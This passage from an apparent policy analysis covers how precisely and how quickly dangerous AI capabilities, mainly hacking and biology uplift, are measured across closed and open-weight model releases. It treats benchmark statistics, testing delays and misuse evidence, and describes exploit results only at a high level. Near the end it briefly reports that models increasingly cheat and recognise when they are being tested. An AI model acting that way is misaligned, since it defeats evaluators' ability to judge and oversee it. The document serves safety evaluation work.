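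The same pattern held in early 2026, when five models raised the record on Epoch AI's scores between 5 February and 23 April. Claude Opus 4.6 added 1.1 points, GPT-5.3 Codex 0.6 on the same day, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.7, GPT-5.4 Pro 1.1 and GPT-5.5 Pro 1.6. All five steps are well within the 4-point buffer in the worked cases above.

The two large steps, o1-preview and o1, account for more than a third of the record's total rise of about 33 points. If the danger threshold were equally likely to lie anywhere in that range, the chance that one of these two models crossed it would be more than one in three. A 6-point step can also skip a 4-point buffer entirely.

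Another large step came in autumn 2026. In September, Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 on the index. In October, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top, with Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above what the trend before Astra would have predicted (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Unless another model briefly held the record in between, the record rose about 7 points at once, more than it did with either o1 model.

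Fable 5.2 scores almost 15 points higher on Epoch's index than GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out less than seven months earlier. That is a rate of about 26 points a year, compared with the 14 assumed in the worked cases. At that rate, a 4-point buffer would give an average of 1.8 months of warning instead of 3.4. Scores shift a little between editions of the index, and a rate based on two models is rough, but a buffer set using the 2025 growth rate is worth rechecking.

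### Ten open-weight models in eleven months

The models above are all closed. Epoch's data also includes ten scored open-weight models released between May 2025 and April 2026:

| Released | Model | ECI | Confidence interval | Rise in the open record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 142.2 | 139.2 to 148.2 | starting point |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.8 | 142.3 to 153.0 | 3.6 |
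| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 140.8 | 135.3 to 148.0 | none |
| 30 September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | 141.4 | 133.0 to 147.0 | none |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.6 | 142.4 to 152.1 | none |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 143.3 to 152.5 | 0.7 |
| 22 December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | 144.6 | 141.6 to 150.5 | none |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 145.1 to 154.6 | 1.8 |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | 146.6 | 143.9 to 153.0 | none |
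| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 | 3.4 |

On average, a new open model arrived every five weeks, but the best open score rose only four times, or about once every twelve weeks. No step was larger than 3.6 points. The last step may have been two smaller ones, because GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 on 7 April and Epoch's table does not record whether its weights were open. In total, the best open score rose 9.4 points, or about 10.5 points a year.

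The confidence intervals of the record-setting models are 9 to 11 points wide, roughly three times the largest step, and each new record lies inside the interval of the model it replaced. Anyone who compared each release only with the previous best would have had weak grounds for saying that open models had improved at all. The improvement is clear only across the whole series, where the interval for Kimi K2.6 starts 0.3 points above the top of the interval for DeepSeek-R1-0528, released eleven months earlier. The small steps look like what supporters of frequent releases describe, but the pattern also closely resembles the critics' example of five releases that all pass, even allowing for errors that the scores share.

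### Hacking by closed models

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports. Both estimates are for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Over three months, the length of those tasks would grow by about 30% at the slower rate and 56% at the faster rate.

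Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends in April 2026. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also could not measure the full size of the jump, because both models completed its longest tasks almost every time, even with a limit on how much text they could process. Without the limit, success rates would have been too high for AISI to estimate a task length reliably.

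Tests on simulated networks left more room to measure improvement among the strongest models. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones (TLO), the 32-step corporate attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later described the two models' results as some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing.

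On the ECI, a general capability index, GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, only 2.1 points above GPT-5.4, which had come out seven weeks earlier. An official who watched only the ECI would have taken it for an ordinary release. A jump in one subject has little effect on an index built from many, so a dangerous capability can rise much faster than general capability.

### Hacking by open-weight models

The most useful evidence on open models comes from three releases in the summer of 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August.

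A joint assessment by the British and American testing bodies (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of TLO on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers therefore judged that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

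The ExploitBench results for the three models come from different testers. The table adds two closed models for comparison, using scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 24% | UK AISI / CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | open | 32% | UK AISI / CAISI |
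| GLM-5.3 | open | 54.4% | Z.ai |

The score rose by 8 percentage points in the month between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and then by 22 points in about another month if Z.ai's figure is right. Scores can also depend on the test run. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in early July, and it scored 24% in the joint assessment later that month, so a gap of 2 or 3 points between separate reports means little. A 22-point rise is far too large to explain this way.

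Z.ai stood to benefit from a high score, and Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that nobody had independently verified the company's results. Several outside groups have since tested GLM-5.3, and their results mostly support the claim.

Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October. It found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Z.ai makes the same claim in its model card, and GLM-5.3's 54.4% is more than double its predecessor's 24%.

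Anthropic's tests support the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 produced almost as many complete exploits as Mythos Preview, which CAISI had scored at 57.2% on the same benchmark. A score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 would fit both results. Anthropic has reasons to rate GLM-5.3 highly, because it competes with Z.ai and argues that the release was dangerous. But the two companies roughly agree on how capable the model is, even though they would prefer opposite conclusions about whether releasing it was wise.

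A second Anthropic test gives weaker support. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. The difference is suggestive, but if two equally able models had four successes between them, one model would have all four one time in eight.

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. Help Net Security reports that GLM-5.3 followed a progression Irregular first saw in closed models with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical. The US National Institute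 of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

The large step from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 was probably real, though its exact size is uncertain. It took only two months, and Z.ai did not train a new base model. Axios reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a 50% gain over GLM-5.2 on the company's own coding test, much less than the gain in building exploits. Further training of an existing base model can raise one skill quickly while other abilities change less, which makes steps in a dangerous capability harder to predict from a model's size or cost.

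Later open models have not clearly repeated the jump. In Hacktron's test with the PHP flaw, described above, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed the first step. They may be stronger than GLM-5.3 at other kinds of attack, but the best open-model performance at building exploits seems to have risen sharply in August and then levelled off for a few months. A developer counting releases during those months would have seen several small capability steps or none, soon after a very large one.

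### How the measure changes the size of a step

On TLO, open models appear to have improved gradually in the average number of steps completed, from 11 to 17. The change in full completions looks more abrupt. AISI and CAISI noted that only closed models had completed the attack before Kimi K3, which did so once in ten attempts.

A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose that a model has the same chance, *p*, of completing each step of the attack, and that its attempt ends at the first failure. It then completes all 32 steps with probability *p*³², and on average completes *p* + *p*² + … + *p*³² steps.

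| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 92% | 10.7 | 7% |
| 94% | 13.5 | 14% |
| 96% | 17.5 | 27% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

GLM-5.2's average corresponds to about a 92% chance of completing each step, and Kimi K3's to about 96%. That modest gain makes full completion roughly three or four times as likely. A model with a 7% chance of full completion would fail ten attempts in a row about half the time, so a tester could easily conclude, wrongly, that it was incapable of the task. Kimi K3 completed the task once, fewer times than expected from the table. This could be chance, or the later steps may be harder than the early ones. AISI saw GLM-5.2 stall around step 11, which suggests that difficulty varies between steps.

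ExploitBench shows the same effect. Its overall score gives credit for each stage a model reaches, and Kimi K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not reach the highest stage, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 flaws, whereas the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. Someone tracking only complete exploits would have seen none from Kimi K3 and then, in Anthropic's tests, success in 12% of GLM-5.3's attempts. Tracking partial scores would have shown improvement in July.

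In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks at which small models did no better than chance and larger models suddenly succeeded. They called these abilities *emergent* and pointed out that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. If dangerous abilities appeared in this way, a series of harmless releases would be no evidence that the next one was harmless.

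Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that most of the sudden jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. Under such scoring, an arithmetic answer with one wrong digit counts as a complete failure, so a model can improve for a long time without its score changing. When they gave credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models' arithmetic scores rose smoothly. Larger sets of questions also showed that the smaller models were already better than chance under strict scoring.

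Wei answered that for many tasks only the exactly correct answer is useful. That applies strongly to hacking, where a company is much better off if an intruder fails at step 31 and its network survives than if the intruder reaches step 32. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, found that some jumps remain when the metric changes. On certain tasks, models stayed near chance until their general error in predicting text fell below a particular level, even when measured with continuous scores.

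Harm may depend on attacks being completed, so a sharp rise in completed attacks is a real change for victims. Testers can often detect the rise in advance if they also record partial progress and run enough attempts. If an ability stays near zero on every measure until it appears, they will have to rely on closed models for warning.

An ECI gain of a given size can raise the score a lot on one benchmark and very little on another. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that converts a model's ECI into an expected score. In an invented example, a 3-point ECI rise centred on the middle of the curve might lift the score from 32% to 68% if the curve is steep, but only from 46% to 54% if it is shallow. Near the bottom or top of the steep curve, the same rise would barely change the score.

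The size and direction of a capability step can depend on the test. From Mythos Preview to GPT-5.5, scores fell about 16 points on ExploitBench, as measured by CAISI, but rose 5 points on CTF-Archive, a set of 285 hacking puzzles.

Test results also depend on how much work the tester lets the model do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. Lyptus estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete half the time had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex could manage tasks of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million *tokens*, the word fragments that models process, and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. At Lyptus's doubling rate, that difference equals about ten months of progress. If testers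 give one release a small budget and the next a large one, the apparent step in capability will mostly reflect the difference in budget.

### Long quiet periods between jumps

The research firm SemiAnalysis objects to drawing one continuous trend. Its report *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. Each era began when a closed laboratory made models much more useful, and other developers then worked out how to copy the advance. Each benchmark belongs to one era, because people design it to separate the models of the day and lose interest once models master it.

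If this is right, people can learn little about the next large step from a long run of small ones. Most releases fall within an era and will look reassuring. The ECI record gives some support to this view, since its two largest steps before autumn 2026 came at the start of the reasoning era.

However, Cloutier and colleagues compare models using a different set of benchmarks for each era, so their scores can't be used to measure the jumps between eras. They also report that in each new era, open models have taken half as long as in the previous one to catch up with the era's first closed model. Three eras give only two halvings, which is too few to establish a trend. But if open developers do copy new methods faster each time, the jump that starts an era will reach open weights sooner, leaving less time for anyone to divide it into smaller steps.

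### What evidence would settle the question

General capability in open models has risen in small, frequent steps, at least in the year to April 2026, but hacking ability has sometimes jumped. Two closed models rose above AISI's trend in a single month, and an open model roughly doubled its predecessor's ability to build exploits in two months. Since release decisions ought to depend on dangerous capabilities, the hacking results deserve more weight, even though they cover far fewer models.

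Three open releases in one summer are too few to show how common such jumps are. GLM-5.3 might be an exception resulting from one company's decision to train hard on cyber tasks, or other developers might do the same next year. To find out, one organisation would have to test every leading open model for several years with the same tasks and token budget. The tasks would have to be hard enough that the best models still fail some of them, and the organisation would have to run enough attempts to tell a 7% success rate from zero. It would also have to publish average progress as well as complete attacks.

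Because the weights are published, testers can still download the ten models in Epoch's series and run them on today's hacking tests. The results would show whether the models' ability to build exploits rose steadily through 2025 or barely changed until the summer of 2026. Testers cannot do this with a closed model once its developer has withdrawn it.

For biology, even the beginning of such a series is hard to find. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models did. The test measured how often the model complied and how detailed its answers were, not whether they were correct. A higher score for a newer model could mean that it knows more biology, or only that it refuses less often.

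## How precisely and how quickly dangerous capabilities are measured

A sharp rise in hacking ability gives warning only if someone measures it before the next release. Tests of an open-weight model are most valuable before its weights come out, when a bad result can still change the decision to release them. In July 2026, British and American government testers evaluated Kimi K3 only a few days before its weights came out.

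### Eleven days with Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. The model's download page, Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), showed a countdown to that date. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability on 23 July. If they had found something alarming, they would have had four days to persuade Moonshot to cancel a release it had already announced.

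Moonshot published the weights on schedule, on 27 July. Willison noted the release that day in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), and Lv reported it the next day in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

AISI and CAISI updated their assessment on 12 August without explaining what they changed. The update does not seem to have added a test of the published weights, although AISI had said in July that it intended to run one. The August text still describes the weights as due by 27 July and still says that the hosting arrangements limited the tests. Its main results match those in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which covered the July version.

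Other government assessments of open-weight models took longer:

| Model | Announced | Weights public | Assessment published | Days after announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | same day | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | same day | 17 July 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | about two weeks later | 30 October 2026 | 77 |

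The date for Kimi K2 Thinking comes from CAISI (2025), and the date for GLM-5.3 is that of the Japanese institute's evaluation. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 in 22 days and published nine days later (CAISI, 2026). AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about 16% in 31 days and 45% in 77.

### One benchmark instead of several

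AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 quickly partly because they ran only a selection of their cyber tests, citing "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". CAISI had downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and run that model on its own servers, but nobody outside Moonshot could yet do this with Kimi K3.

CAISI combines results from several benchmarks into one cyber score with a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and the gap between the two determines the model's chance of solving the task. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. A model that solves half the tasks of a given difficulty would solve 91% of them with 400 more points.

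Testing a model on more tasks gives a more precise estimate of its ability. AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's overall cyber score only on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, while the other models' scores drew on more tasks from several areas of hacking. Kimi K3's score therefore has a wider confidence interval.

Even the wider interval may leave out part of the uncertainty. All 41 tasks involve exploiting flaws in one browser engine, and a model can be much better at other kinds of hacking. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them in depth. An overall score based on ExploitBench alone would underrate such a model. The simulated network attack, TLO, provided some check on Kimi K3's result, because it also placed the model above GLM-5.2 and below the best American models.

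### What ten attempts can show

Kimi K3 completed TLO in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45% (the 95% confidence interval). A model with a true rate of 0.3% would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 2.5% of the time, and a model with a true rate of 45% would succeed at most once about as often.

When a model fails all *n* attempts, testers can rule out only success rates above *p*, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025. Kimi K3 did not achieve a full exploit on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, so the upper limit on its success rate is about 9%. The table gives other results for comparison.

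| Result | True rates it is consistent with |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 of 10 (Kimi K3 on TLO) | 0.3% to 45% |
| 6 of 10 (Claude Mythos Preview on TLO) | 26% to 88% |
| 0 of 41 (Kimi K3, full exploits) | 0% to 9% |
| 50 of 410 (GLM-5.3, full exploits) | 9% to 16% |

These ranges treat every attempt as independent and equally difficult, which is only roughly true of 41 different flaws.

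An attacker may need only one success. If a model could exploit 9% of similar flaws, someone who tried it on 20 of them would have about an 85% chance of getting at least one working exploit. A score of 0 out of 41 is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

Kimi K3's failure on all 41 tasks is better evidence of how it compares with GLM-5.3. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 had a 12% success rate in Anthropic's tests. A model with that success rate would fail all 41 tasks at most about once in 200 runs of the full set. If the two sets of testers used similar methods, Kimi K3 was almost certainly worse than GLM-5.3 at completing exploits.

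The ten TLO attempts are less informative. If two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as 1 out of 10 against 6 out of 10 about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the simple calculation given earlier, the average progress of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 on TLO implied completion rates of about 7% and 27%. Testers would need about 50 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting this smaller gap.

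AISI estimated that a full-length TLO run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so 50 attempts would cost about $2,300. Some models would cost more, but for an open-weight model of this kind, the number of runs depends more on access and staff time than on computing costs.

Scores that give credit for partial progress are more precise. CAISI gave a standard error of 0.9 points for GLM-5.2's first ExploitBench score. If the model's score in the joint assessment was equally precise, a difference of more than 2.5 points between the two would be significant. They differ by 3 points, which chance alone does not easily explain, so some difference in how the testers ran the benchmark probably contributed. Even so, the test could detect Kimi K3's 8-point advantage over GLM-5.2.

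### Scores that understate what a model can do

AISI suspects that its scores for open-weight models are consistently slightly too low, but it gives no figure for the error. Running more attempts would not correct it.

Small changes in method can affect a model's test scores. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used an instruction recommended by Z.ai that told the model how to set out its answers. Without it, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. An official tester can look up such advice, but attackers have months to find improvements that the developer never published.

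Specialised software around a model may help more. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that the security company Semgrep tested how well AI systems detect one common type of access-control flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53 to 61%. GLM-5.2 also solved 28 of 59 hacking puzzles from another company, Graphistry, while Graphistry's own tool, running a Claude Opus model, solved 35. Neither result shows how much GLM-5.2 would gain from better software, because the systems used different models.

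In November, two open-weight models matched or beat all five closed models inside one such system. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the Israeli company A Security gave all seven models the same set of four cooperating AI agents and asked them to find planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Each test environment contained 14 flaws, so the difference between the two is about one flaw. The same DeepSeek model had failed at the first step of Hacktron's harder PHP test, so an official test that resembled only one of these tasks would have given a poor idea of the model's performance on the other.

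*Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test of ten simulated break-ins that ranked GLM-5.1 above Claude Opus 4.6. But AISI found that GLM-5.1's successor, GLM-5.2, only matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and fell behind it on TLO. The private test may have drawn out more of the open model's ability, or its tasks may have suited GLM-5.1 better.

None of these comparisons gives a value for under-elicitation, the *e* in the warning-time formula. To measure it, testers could run the same open-weight model on the same tasks, once with their standard tools and once with the best tools they can obtain. They could also retrain the model first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, which made little difference to exploit development because the model refused none of the ten tasks CAISI checked for refusals. GLM-5.2 did refuse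 some biological questions, so leaving refusals in place could hide more of its knowledge in that area.

Scores can also be too high if a model has memorised code used in the test. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so, Help Net Security reports. Such a model might do worse on private software it had never seen. A Security avoided this problem by creating new applications for its test.

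### A slower test in biology

Written biology tests are quick to run, but strong models now score at least as well as human experts on them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions, on writing laboratory protocols and on troubleshooting experiments. Those results do not show whether a novice with a model's help could carry out the laboratory work.

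Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised trial of 153 novices. They ran it from June to August 2025 and published it in February 2026. One group could use language models while working in a laboratory, and the other had only the internet. The main measure was how many people completed the whole set of tasks. In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) did, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the other group.

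With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a statistically significant difference only about one time in four.

The researchers also pooled the separate tasks in a *post-hoc* analysis, meaning one they had not planned as the main test before seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter, made no difference or more than doubled it.

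The trial's interval includes 1 and extends above 2, so the release decision depends on the developer's standard of evidence. A developer that withholds a model only when the evidence shows an increase would release this one, while a developer that releases only when the evidence rules out a doubling would withhold it. If precision improves with the square root of the number of participants, a trial would need about 540 people for the interval around an estimate of 1.4 to exclude the possibility of no effect.

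The result is even weaker evidence about the next model. Between the end of the trial and its publication, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 each raised the open-weight record on the ECI. Five more models raised the overall record between 5 February and 23 April 2026. A later model might have given novices much more help, or they might have run into the same practical difficulties in the laboratory. Someone would have to repeat the trial to find out, and the model they tested would again be out of date by the time they published.

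### When developers have to test

Many developers leave themselves free to decide when a new test is necessary. Stelling and colleagues criticise the discretionary language in safety frameworks, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", because outsiders can't predict what a company will do. They also calculated that a company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every point would score only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes testing. This was the lowest score of the four areas they assessed.

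A rule that calls for new tests after a noticeable jump in capability also works only if somebody notices the jump. A company that waited for a surprising ECI score before running its cyber tests might never have run them on GPT-5.5.

Fixed intervals avoid that problem, but even the three months that Anthropic first set, and later extended to six, can be too long. Z.ai, which was not subject to Anthropic's rules, announced GLM-5.3 just 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2, so a developer testing every three months could have missed the entire jump in exploit development. Anthropic's compute trigger would have required a test only if the additional training counted as a fourfold increase.

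Google DeepMind's more flexible rule ties the alert to the next full assessment. This protects the company only if it can forecast progress until then, which developers cannot always do. GLM-5.3's hacking ability, for example, surprised its own developer.

For open weights, the release itself should trigger an evaluation, however recently the developer tested an earlier version. Regular tests during training would still help, because they give the developer time to prepare for a bad result. Tse and colleagues argue that the capability level that triggers an evaluation should also be lower than for a closed model, whose hosted safeguards can reduce some of the risk.

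### Tests that models outgrow

A test has to be hard enough to distinguish one model from the next. When most strong models get nearly everything right, the test is *saturated*, and it can't show how much better the newest model is.

AISI built a harder simulated network called Zero Energy to reduce this problem. Unlike TLO, it has no deliberately planted route for the attacker, and it includes automated defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. AISI could see that the newer models were much better, but the success rate went from zero to 100% with nothing in between, so the test was of little use for tracking a capability as it approached a threshold.

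The two successful models still differed in speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429 per success, and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. A saturated test can therefore remain partly useful if testers record the time and cost of each success.

Even a hardened test like Zero Energy is far from a real attack. The task was easier because no human defenders watched the network, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI also thought that better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could each improve the models' results.

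Harder tests take longer and cost more to build. Chris Canal, head of the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a benchmark based on serious unpublished flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At those prices, a set as large as ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws, would cost about $2 million to $4 million before anyone ran a model.

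The testers also complained about access. Some now had days instead of weeks to examine a model before release. They often shared a single connection that limited how many requests they could send. At GPT-6 Astra's median speed on Zero Energy, ten attempts run one after another would take almost 18 days. A tester with less time would have to make fewer attempts, so the result would be less precise.

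Companies give this access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers therefore have to stay on good terms with them. He also warned that models increasingly cheat and learn to recognise when someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently during a test, its score could be misleading no matter how many times testers repeat the test.

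### Hosted access before the weights

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after giving outsiders some access to the model, and Z.ai waited two weeks with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai spent those two weeks on safety evaluation with its security partners.

This is a sensible precaution, because CAISI could report on GLM-5.2 only after anyone could download it. But both waiting periods were shorter than the 22 days CAISI needed to test GLM-5.2 on several benchmarks, and the 31 days it needed to publish.

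Testers with only hosted access also can't usually retrain the model to see what an attacker could get out of it. CAISI avoids developers' hosted services when it can download the weights, and cautions that those services may give different results. Moonshot could have avoided both problems by giving AISI and CAISI a confidential copy of the weights. The institutes could then have run as many tests as their own computers allowed, although Moonshot would have had to trust two foreign governments with the file. It might have been more willing to trust a testing company or a Chinese institute.

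A waiting period of about six weeks would allow three weeks for testing, one for repeating any surprising result and two for a decision. At 14 ECI points a year, it would delay open models by about 1.6 points of progress. It would also delay defenders who need to run a model on their own machines. The delay seems reasonable for models close to the danger threshold, but unnecessary for weak models that repeat what older ones can do.

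The developer also has to be willing to change its plans. A public countdown makes this harder, because a delay would show every customer that something went wrong. Moonshot could have announced that it would publish the weights after an assessment, without giving a date, and said beforehand which results would make it wait.

### The precision and speed a warning needs

Ideally, test results should arrive before a model's weights are released, or at least before the next open-weight model comes out. The open models that Epoch AI scored appeared about every five weeks on average, so CAISI's delays of 31 and 36 days were roughly as long as the gap between releases. At that pace, officials would often learn about one model just as another came out.

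The test also has to detect an ordinary step. The largest rise in the open-weight ECI record between May 2025 and April 2026 was 3.6 points. By the rule of thumb given earlier, testers would need a standard error of about 0.9 points to detect a step that size four times out of five. Epoch AI's intervals for these models are 9 to 11 points wide, which suggests a standard error of about 2.5 points if they are 95% intervals. For hacking, about 50 attempts per model on a network like TLO would be a good start, with partial progress recorded on every attempt.

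With the same 4-point buffer and growth of 14 points a year, the warning-time formula gives a slightly negative average warning if scores are 3 points too low and results take a month. Cutting the delay to a week would raise the average to about 0.6 months. Keeping the one-month delay but reducing the error to 1 point would raise it to about 1.6 months. In this example, testers would gain more warning by finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities than by publishing three weeks sooner.

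The delay matters much more for laboratory trials in biology. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their trial ended. At the same rate of growth, a developer relying on such a trial would need a 7-point buffer just to raise the average warning to zero, even if the trial measured perfectly how much the model helps novices. Testing a closed model first might not make up the time, because AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts open models only four to eight months behind closed ones.

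## What misuse after release has shown, and how late

If tests are late or imprecise, developers may still learn from what people do with a model after its release. This helps only if evidence of harm from one release arrives before the next. GLM-5.3 is a useful case because its developer announced in advance that it was unusually good at hacking, so many people were watching for the consequences.

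### GLM-5.3 by date

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for about two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Axios reported that on the same day Z.ai opened a website listing what it said were more than 2,400 security flaws found by its GLM models. Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

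According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, before the two-week delay on the full model's weights had ended. Anthropic later gave Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. Kumari reports that Flash combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with $20.40 of spending and 20 minutes of a person's attention. Attackers could therefore download some of the family's hacking ability during the delay.

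The full weights followed around the end of August. Time in the table is counted from 28 August. The estimates of how many other open models would have come out before each later sign assume one release every five weeks, the average in Epoch AI's list of scored models.

| Sign | Made public | Days after the weights | Expected open releases by then | Tied to GLM-5.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | by 1 October | 34 | about 1 | yes |
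| Epoch AI's Firefox exploits | 29 October | 62 | about 2 | yes |
| FBI alert about an AI hacking kit | 13 November | 77 | about 2 | not established |
| Google's report of attacks without human direction | 17 November | 81 | about 2 | not established |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro were both public by mid-November, so an estimate of two is probably not too high. If Z.ai had kept to its earlier pace of one model every 59 days, it would have announced another on 12 October, after Anthropic's tests but before Epoch's.

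The two signs that clearly concern GLM-5.3 both came from researchers, not criminals. In the Epoch AI study, the model built exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 each. Epoch, as quoted by Lambert, describes the result as a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with Firefox.

*Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), a Russian account of the study, adds that each exploit took the model 12 to 48 hours. All six used a previously unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox on 27 October after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt against Chrome cost about $100,000 and failed. Epoch's results show that the model was a serious danger to one widely used browser, but that a better-defended browser could resist it.

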